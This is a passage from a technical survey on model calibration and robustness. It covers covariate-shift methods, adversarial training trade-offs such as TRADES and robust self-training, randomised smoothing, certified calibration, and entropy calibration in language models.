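A worst-case argument can also make caution selective. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A hospital might, for instance, start seeing older patients whose symptoms mean the same as before. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, adapt the forecasting game to this case. The forecaster pays log loss on the new inputs, while Nature's labels only have to match certain feature averages in the original training data. The minimax prediction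 is

$$p_k(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)}\, z_k(x)\right),$$

where $P_s(x)$ and $P_t(x)$ measure how common the input is in the training data and the new data.

This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. An input that is half as common in the training data as in the new data gets a temperature of 2. If it is a tenth as common, the temperature is 10, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The prediction approaches uniform as the input becomes rarer in the training data relative to the new data, and it can become more confident when the input is more common in the training data. Scaling the logits by this ratio doesn't change the predicted class, although training with it can change the logits themselves.

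The method needs unlabelled examples of the new inputs. A second network learns to tell them apart from the training inputs, and its output gives the ratio. If that output gives an input a 20% chance of having come from the training data, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The two networks train together, so the estimated ratio may differ from the true one. The guarantee therefore applies only to the idealised method, and only if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged.

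The method also includes a term inspired by label smoothing and the confidence penalty, with a strength $r$ between 0 and 1. When the network makes predictions, this term divides all the logits by $1 + r$, which applies the same temperature to every input in addition to the selective one.

On three sets of images with large shifts, the method was better calibrated than temperature scaling but tended to be underconfident. On the ImageNet-v2 images that people found hardest to match to their labels, its reported ECE was 1.3%, compared with 26.2% for temperature scaling. For some easier groups, it was below 0.2%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have an ECE above 0.2% by chance on a few thousand images, so these figures need confirmation.

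More cautious predictions can also improve accuracy indirectly. FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled images, treats its own confident predictions as labels and trains the network to make the same predictions on heavily altered copies of the images, so confident mistakes become wrong labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and unlabelled images from another collection, STL-10, the robust method raised FixMatch's accuracy from 59.6% to 69.4% on STL-10 and from 91.6% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

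### A different kind of consistency

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves when a model's calibration survives covariate shift. Calibration carries over to the new data exactly when, for every prediction the model makes, the inputs that receive that prediction have the same average true label probabilities in the old and new data. *Consistency* here means that these averages are equal, not that the model gives similar predictions for an image and its perturbed copy.

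Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two kinds of input, one with a true probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.7. If the two kinds are equally common, the model is calibrated. If the first kind makes up 90% of new data, the average true probability is 0.88 and the model is underconfident. If it makes up only 10%, the average is 0.72 and the model is overconfident. If both kinds had a true probability of 0.8, the model would be calibrated for any mix of the two.

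The clinic model shows how much the two meanings of consistency differ. Its consistency penalty is always zero, but at a clinic where only 50% of patients are healthy, its confidence of 0.7 is too high by 0.2. A model with no pointwise calibration error would stay calibrated after any covariate shift.

The expectation consistency loss groups predictions into bins and penalises the difference between the two averages in each bin. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them with an extra output layer trained on the labelled data. If this layer is overconfident on the new inputs, the two averages can agree even though the model is badly calibrated. The loss also only transfers calibration from the original data to the new inputs, so the model must already be calibrated on the original data.

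Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits, training on two and testing on the third. The table gives ECE in percent and the change in accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points. "Robust learning" is the method with a separate temperature for each input.

| Test digits and network | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Robust learning | Expectation consistency | Accuracy change |
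|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 22.3 | 8.5 | −0.92 |
| USPS, LeNet-5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 15.5 | 8.1 | −0.85 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 23.7 | 21.5 | +1.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | +2.12 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 42.0 | 38.4 | −1.15 |

Temperature scaling fitted on the original data barely improved calibration. Both methods that used unlabelled examples from the new collection did much better, and on SVHN the difference between them was close to the variation between runs. Neither made the SVHN networks well calibrated, whereas calibration with labels from the new data reduced their ECE to about 1% or less.

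Accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, but the SVHN networks had little accuracy to lose. An ECE of 80.8% that comes from overconfidence means the network was right at most 19.2% of the time, while random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. Lowering such a network's confidence makes it less misleading but no better at recognizing digits.

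## Adversarial consistency and the loss of clean accuracy

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Random noise seldom produces such alterations, so a network can be stable under noise and still misclassify adversarial examples. Training with an adversarial consistency penalty therefore involves searching for the nearby input that changes the prediction most, and penalising that change. Networks trained this way misclassify far fewer adversarial examples, but they often lose around ten percentage points of clean accuracy and can become underconfident on unaltered images.

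### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, a penalty that later work still uses as a baseline. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x) \parallel p(x')\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. The maximum covers every image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. In most of the CIFAR experiments below, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range, which people hardly notice.

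Training can only approximate this maximum:

1. Add tiny random noise to the image, because the KL divergence has zero slope at $x$ itself.
2. Shift every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the divergence.
3. Pull back any value that has moved too far.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times for each image. Every repetition needs another pass through the network, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

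An earlier method by Madry and co-authors, which most papers call *adversarial training*, applies cross-entropy with the true label to the altered image and does not use the original. TRADES applies cross-entropy to the original image instead, and adds a second term that needs no label.

The 2019 formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions instead of their KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so minimising it also rewards confident clean predictions. Common implementations use the KL divergence, which does not include this reward.

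### Natural error and boundary error

The *robust error* is the worst-case error over all images within the allowed distance. An input can add to it in two ways. If the network misclassifies the original image, the input adds to the *natural error*. If it classifies the original correctly but misclassifies an altered version, the input adds to the *boundary error*, because the decision boundary passes close to the image. No input can add to both, so

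$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

One TRADES network correctly classified 84.9% of clean images and 56.6% of attacked ones. Its natural error was therefore 15.1%, its robust error 43.4% and its boundary error 28.3%.

The two terms of the TRADES loss target these two errors. The supporting proof covers two classes, where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ gives the prediction:

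$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\bigl(R_\phi - R_\phi^*\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\bigl(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ is a training loss such as the logistic loss, $R_\phi$ is its average, and stars mark the lowest achievable values. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess training loss into excess classification errors, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. When the two predictions disagree, $f(x)f(x')$ is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1, so the last term is never smaller than the boundary error.

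Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound of this form can be tighter than theirs for every distribution of data. Their bound can still be loose in a particular case. For a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s, the bound was 1.24%, while the measured robust error was 0.57%. The version for more than two classes uses the same idea but lacks this proof.

The same work gives an example where the two goals conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labeled in stripes of width $\epsilon$, alternately negative and positive. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an input of 0.43 is negative, but shifting it by 0.1 moves it into a positive stripe.

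| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on every stripe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A very small penalty favours the first classifier, and a very large one favours the second. The conflict is unavoidable here because the perturbation changes the right answer.

### How accuracy changes with the strength of the penalty

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked each with a 20-step search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

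| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As $\beta$ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a much easier task, the same range of $\beta$ reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

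With a Wide ResNet, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 95.3% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under attack, while TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under attack. A consistency penalty with random Gaussian noise kept clean accuracy at 94.6%, but only 0.15% of its predictions survived the attack. Random noise therefore cannot replace the search for the worst perturbation.

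Attacking a network gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed more often. The TRADES network's robust accuracy falls from 56.6% to 53.1% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks.

### A real conflict or too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the conflict between accuracy and robustness suggested by the striped example does not explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. People can classify an image correctly with or without a change they cannot see, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Limited model capacity is not a convincing explanation either, because large networks can fit even random labels. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial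 and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

They instead attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data. Their argument uses linear regression without noise, where the true model fits every original and perturbed input perfectly. An example with three features shows how adding correctly labelled data can still raise the error.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. Many weights fit this input. Training yields the smallest ones, (0, 0, 1), so only the first weight is wrong. Now add the input (1, 1, 0), which also has the label 1, as a perturbed copy of the first input would. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The added input moves the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away.

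This can help or hurt, depending on how much each feature varies in new data. If the first two features are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. If both have an average square of 1, the error falls to 0.5. With enough data to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

The harm comes from how training fills in what the data leave open. Unlabelled inputs can help because they show which features vary most, and therefore which mistakes would be costly. *Robust self-training*, which several groups had already proposed, uses them as follows:

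1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

In the three-feature case, the robust model should fit both labelled inputs and otherwise keep its predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to the ordinary model's. This gives weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 1) and an expected squared error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training has a clean error no higher than the ordinary model's and a robust error equal to its own clean error.

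Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but the method also helped on CIFAR-10. The researchers used a Wide ResNet and 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Consistency only on unlabelled images | Yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
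| Self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The unlabelled images also raised the ordinary network's accuracy, to 96.4%, so that is the fair baseline. On that basis, the extra images cut the loss of clean accuracy by about 40%, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. Training for consistent predictions on these images improved clean accuracy only when it also used the ordinary model's labels for them.

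Robust training does not always reduce clean accuracy. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%. But clean accuracy fell by several points in the experiments described earlier, which used rotations of up to 60 degrees.

Each explanation can be right for different perturbations. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and co-authors proved in 2020 that the conflict remains even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the right answer. With weaker perturbations, the gap can grow and then shrink as the amount of data increases.

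### The gap in recent work

*Robust Alignment* attributes the loss of clean accuracy to training images close to the decision boundary. In an experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these were images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Weakening the training perturbations on these images raised clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, whereas weakening them on all the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength perturbations on the boundary images seem to complicate the boundary without adding much robustness.

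Their method uses weaker perturbations for such images and adds a new consistency penalty. It augments an image in two ways and finds an adversarial example for each version. It then blends the two adversarial examples and penalises the difference between the prediction for that blend and the same blend of the predictions for the two augmented images. Predictions can therefore change gradually as the image changes, whereas TRADES penalises any change in prediction within the allowed distance.

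The table compares this method with adversarial training plus weight averaging, and with MMA (2020), ReBAT (2023) and RPAT (2025), three other methods that aim for a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. All use a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
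| Weight averaging | 83.5 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 25.8 |
| MMA | 85.5 | 37.2 | 60.6 | 18.4 |
| ReBAT | 82.1 | 50.7 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| RPAT | 82.3 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 27.6 |
| Robust Alignment | 82.8 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 28.1 |

The 2026 method improved both kinds of accuracy over the 2025 one, but by less than a point each. Its clean accuracy is still about 12 points below that of the ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18 networks in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), which reach 94.3% and 94.5% on CIFAR-10.

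By convention, these comparisons exclude extra training data, which may matter more than the choice of method. *Robust Alignment* reached 87.5% clean accuracy with a Wide ResNet, and 57.6% to 58.2% accuracy under gradient attacks of different lengths. In 2020, robust self-training had reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% under attack with the same architecture and extra data. The attacks were not identical, but a four-point advantage in clean accuracy at similar robustness fits the view that much of the loss comes from too little data.

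### Certified robustness from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that does not depend on how clever an attacker is. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, runs the network on every copy, and predicts the class that comes up most often. If the network gives this class for a share $p_1$ of all noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$$

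can change the smoothed prediction. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and length means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 0.9 guarantees a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 guarantees 1.16. Since $p_1$ comes from a finite sample, practitioners use a cautious estimate of it. In the experiments below, this took 100,000 noisy copies per image and left a 0.1% chance of error.

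The guarantee grows as the network's answers become more consistent under noise, so a consistency penalty is a natural way to increase it. Jeong and Shin, in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train the network on noisy images with ordinary cross-entropy and add

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar{p}(x) \parallel p(x+\delta)\bigr) + \eta\,H\bigl(\bar{p}(x)\bigr),$$

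where $\bar{p}(x)$ is the average prediction over the noise $\delta$. The second term pushes entropy down, the opposite of the confidence penalty. It is there because a strong consistency term alone often drove predictions toward the uniform distribution. Jeong and Shin usually fixed $\eta$ at 0.5 and adjusted only $\lambda$.

The table shows results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The rows without a $\lambda$ come from training on noisy images alone. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius. Wrong predictions count as zero in the average radius.

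| $\sigma$ | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | – | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 77.8 | 57.4 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0.552 |
| 0.5 | – | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 0.720 |
| 1.0 | – | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 0.542 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 48.1 | 39.3 | 29.9 | 0.734 |
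| 1.0 | 10 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 0.756 |

Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the noise. Without any penalty, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 29 points, while adding the penalty changes it by less than two points in either direction. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by 14.2 points. On ImageNet with the same noise, $\lambda = 5$ lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 57% to 55% and raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 46% to 50%, though that test used only 500 images.

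Training with the penalty also takes less computing time than SmoothAdv, the main competing method, which attacks the smoothed network during training. On CIFAR-10, training took 8.7 hours with the penalty, 23.1 with SmoothAdv, and 4.6 with noise alone. At $\sigma = 0.5$, SmoothAdv's average radius was 0.717, about the same as with the penalty.

A very large $\lambda$ leads back to a useless solution. On MNIST with $\lambda = 50$, Jeong and Shin found that the smoothed network often gave the largest possible guarantee for any input, while its accuracy could fall to chance. Using the vote shares as confidences, as Consistency Calibration does, would give such a network nearly 100% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

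### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same architecture. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, and found that the robust networks were consistently less overconfident on both clean and attacked images. But any method that lowers all confidences improves this measure, even if it makes correct predictions underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues also conclude that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data.

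Their ECE results are hard to use. They report an average of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for robust ones. A network that is right on 95% of images with a confidence near 1 has an ECE of about 0.05, so 0.67 cannot be ECE in the usual sense. Some of the ordinary networks also had low clean accuracy. One very large Wide ResNet reached only 87.9%, while smaller ones reached 95%.

Adversarial training can make a network's confidence much better at separating right predictions from wrong ones under attack, but slightly worse on clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary Wide ResNet had an AUROC of 0.933 for this separation, compared with 0.885 for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Under a gradient attack, the adversarially trained network's AUROC was 0.964, while the ordinary network's fell to 0.278, which means that its wrong predictions usually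 had higher confidence than its right ones.

Two robust networks with modified architectures came closer to ordinary networks on clean images. A PreActResNet-18 with modified downsampling had a clean AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.896 for the ordinary network and 0.852 for another robust one. A Wide ResNet with learnable activation functions reached 0.897. Each result comes from a single published network or design, so other differences in training could be responsible.

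Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give clearer evidence of underconfidence. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training. They then used attacks that change the confidence but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. The table gives ECE in percent, with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The perturbations were at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

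| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Raise probability of predicted class | 5.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| Lower probability of predicted class | 11.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 13.5 |
| Lower probability of true class | 18.8 | 23.5 | 47.2 | 11.6 |

On unattacked images, adversarial training raised ECE from 3.1% to 20.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.7% to 9.0% on ImageNet. Attacks that raised the confidence of the adversarially trained networks improved their calibration, and attacks that lowered it made calibration worse, which suggests that these networks were underconfident. On ImageNet, adversarial training did limit the damage from the worst attack, which raised the ordinary network's ECE to 47.2%.

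The penalty probably contributes to this underconfidence. Like the noise penalty, it pushes the network toward similar confidence on two sets of images that it classifies with different accuracy. If a network is right on 85% of clean images and 57% of attacked ones, an average confidence of 70% on both makes it underconfident by 15 percentage points on the clean images and overconfident by 13 on the attacked ones.

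### Smoothing labels according to how easily an image can be attacked

Adversarial attacks can also improve calibration without making a network robust. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest perturbation that changed an ordinary network's prediction for each test image, then sorted the images by perturbation size into ten equal groups. Predictions were generally most overconfident for the images that were easiest to attack, while ECE was close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its easiest group was fairly well calibrated.

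Their training method gives each group its own amount of label smoothing:

1. Attack an ordinary network to sort the training and validation images into ten groups each.
2. Start training with one-hot labels.
3. After every epoch, compare confidence with accuracy in each validation group. If confidence is too high, lower the true class's target probability in the matching training group, and if it is too low, raise the target.

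For example, if a validation group has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, a step size of 0.1 lowers the target from 1 to 0.99. Validation images are necessary because a network's confidence is close to 1 on almost all of its training images.

On CIFAR-100, the method reduced a Wide ResNet's ECE from 6.1% to 2.3%, compared with 2.8% for ordinary label smoothing and 4.3% for temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at 79.2%. On corrupted images, ECE fell from 18.2% to 13.2%, not much below the 14.0% from temperature scaling. The best version recomputed the attacks throughout training, which is slow. Sorting the images once in advance gave an ECE of 2.6% on CIFAR-100 and 14.2% on the corrupted images.

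The advantage over ordinary label smoothing was larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where a ResNet-29 had an ECE of 6.4% instead of 10.1%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did about as well on these images, with an ECE of 6.5%, and did better on corrupted ImageNet images.

Qin and colleagues also tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches the network to be less confident on adversarial examples. It barely changed ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images and raised it from 6.1% to 8.0% on CIFAR-100. Using attacks to find the doubtful examples was therefore more useful for clean calibration than training on the attacked images.

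Ordinary label smoothing damages the ranking of predictions by lowering the scores of those most likely to be right the most. Smoothing more on easily attacked images might avoid this, but ECE cannot show whether it does. The best related evidence comes from a test of detecting unfamiliar images, which used confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones. AUROC was 0.885 with this adaptive smoothing and 0.832 with ordinary label smoothing.

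### Certified calibration

A guarantee that the predicted class will not change does not ensure that its confidence will stay the same. Emde and colleagues therefore ask how badly calibrated a smoothed network could become if an attacker perturbed every input by up to a radius $R$. For each prediction, they need to guarantee that the class stays the same and that its confidence stays between a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$.

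The worst Brier score is easy to find. They use a version that compares only the top confidence with 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker does most damage by moving right predictions to their lower limits and wrong ones to their upper limits:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose ten predictions have a confidence of 0.8, eight of them are right, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The score is 0.16 without an attack and 0.234 in the worst case.

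ECE is harder because the damage depends on which predictions share a bin. In the same example, ECE starts at zero. If 0.7 and 0.9 fall in different bins, lowering confidence to 0.7 on the right predictions and raising it to 0.9 on the wrong ones gives an ECE of $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. If one bin covers the whole range, the same changes give an ECE of only 0.06, and the attacker does better by moving all ten confidences to 0.7, which gives 0.10.

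Emde and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem that chooses a bin and a confidence for every prediction. They can solve it only approximately and may miss the worst combination, so their result is an estimate of the worst ECE, not a strict upper limit.

They also propose *adversarial calibration training*, which trains the network on perturbations chosen to worsen its Brier score or ECE instead of its accuracy. They report that this can improve certified calibration.

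Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, estimate limits for each confidence bin without smoothing or retraining the network. For bin $k$, their limit on the gap between accuracy and confidence under any perturbation of length up to $R$ is

$$\text{measured gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R.$$

The square root allows for the limited number of images, $m_k$, with an error probability $\alpha$ of 5%. The last term allows for changes in confidence, where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin. With a measured gap of 0.05, 200 images, a slope of 1.5 and a radius of 0.1, the limit is $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30$. The formula applies only to images far enough from the bin's edges to stay inside it.

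Fillioux and colleagues tested the limits on 11 medical image tasks. When the test data resembled the validation data, the limits held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers. Two simpler methods measured calibration on perturbed validation images and used the result as the limit, which held in only about 34% to 48% of bins. But the new limits were much looser. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Looseness matters because a gap can never exceed 1, so a limit of 1 would hold in every bin without being useful.

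On three tasks where the test data differed from the validation data, the limits held less often. With a ResNet-18, the share of bins where they held fell to between 23% and 57%.

These limits are not strict guarantees either. The method measures the slope only at the original image, and confidence could change faster elsewhere within the radius. The square-root term covers chance variation in accuracy but not a loss of accuracy caused by the attack. The predicted class cannot change while its confidence stays above 0.5. Below 0.5, another class could overtake it, so the certificate is weakest for the uncertain predictions that a doctor would most need to check.

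## Entropy and calibration in training language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each prediction is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes. To generate text, the model samples one token at a time and adds it to the input for the next prediction. Small errors can then grow as the text gets longer, so good calibration at each step on real text does not guarantee that a long generated text is as random as it should be.

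### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a test for whole texts that Braverman and co-authors introduced in 2020. Let $\hat{p}$ be the model and $p^*$ the distribution of real text after a given prompt. The model is *entropy calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y})] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}[-\log \hat{p}(Y)].$$

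If a language model is calibrated, the entropy of its own output equals its log loss on real text. If the entropy is 4 nats per token and the log loss on human stories is 3, the model is underconfident. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Like ECE, this test compares averages, and a useless model can pass it. A model that gives all $V$ tokens the same probability at every step has entropy and log loss both equal to $\log V$ per token, so it is perfectly entropy calibrated even though its output is gibberish.

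For an ordinary classifier, temperature scaling brings entropy and log loss into line. Let $s = 1/T$, and let $p_s$ be the tempered distribution, proportional to $p^s$. Then

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{NLL}}{ds} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim p_s}[\log p(\hat{Y})] - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}[\log p(Y)].$$

At the best temperature, the derivative of the average NLL with respect to temperature is zero, which makes the average entropy equal to the average NLL. Braverman and co-authors showed that the same holds for text if the temperature applies to the probabilities of whole texts. But this requires a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $50{,}000^{1000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Tempering each next-token distribution separately is easy, but it makes the average entropy and NLL equal only when the preceding text is real.

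### Why errors accumulate

A language model is trained on real text, but when it generates text, each prediction depends increasingly on its own earlier output. An odd token creates a context unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction more uncertain and another odd token more likely. Braverman and co-authors proved that if a model's KL divergence from real text is $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit grows from 0.11 at the first step to 3.17 at step 1,000.

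One might expect larger models with more training data to avoid the problem. Cao and colleagues examine this with a simple model of how texts derail. The $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and the generator derails after producing any token that it saw only once among $m$ training tokens. The chance of producing such a token at each step is proportional to

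$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a thousand times more data reduces this chance tenfold. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the same increase reduces it by a factor of only 1.9, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare tokens. The measured value of $\alpha$ was 0.92 for Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for computer code, so results on code should improve faster with scale. The formula strictly applies only when $\alpha$ is above 1, so it is a rough guide for Wikipedia.

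### Model size, truncated sampling and instruction tuning

Cao and colleagues tested this prediction on *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token kept rising over the course of the models' own output, while log loss per token on real text stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on.

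Larger models were hardly better on prose. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent near 0 for the two older families and about −0.13 for the newer ones. For code, the exponents were about −0.2 and −0.35. At an exponent of −0.1, reducing the gap tenfold requires a ten-billion-fold increase in scale, while at −0.35 it requires about a 700-fold increase. These exponents are close to the predicted ones, but three datasets are too few to establish that rare tokens are the cause. Differences in training data may explain why the newer families improve faster, but the developers of three of the four families have not published theirs.

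In practice, people control entropy when they sample, by lowering the temperature, keeping only the $k$ most likely tokens (*top-k*), or keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (*top-p*). These methods make text more coherent but less varied. Cao and colleagues measured the loss of variety as log loss on human text, because a model that avoids unusual words gives a low probability to human text that contains them. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the temperature that made the two equal was similar for small and large models.

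Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, had the same two effects. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy, though this did not happen in every model family. A tuned model can therefore give long, coherent answers even when errors accumulate in its base model.

### Lowering entropy without raising log loss

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method changes each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token:

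$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \exp\bigl\{(1 + a_t)\log p(v) - a_t H_{\text{future}}(v)\bigr\}$$

Here $H_{\text{future}}(v)$ is the entropy of all the text that would follow token $v$, and $a_t$ is the strength of the adjustment at step $t$. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the text after them would have entropies of 10 and 8 nats. With $a_t = 0.1$, ordinary tempering would raise the likelier token's probability to 0.61, while the new rule would lower it to 0.56 because that token leads to more uncertain text.

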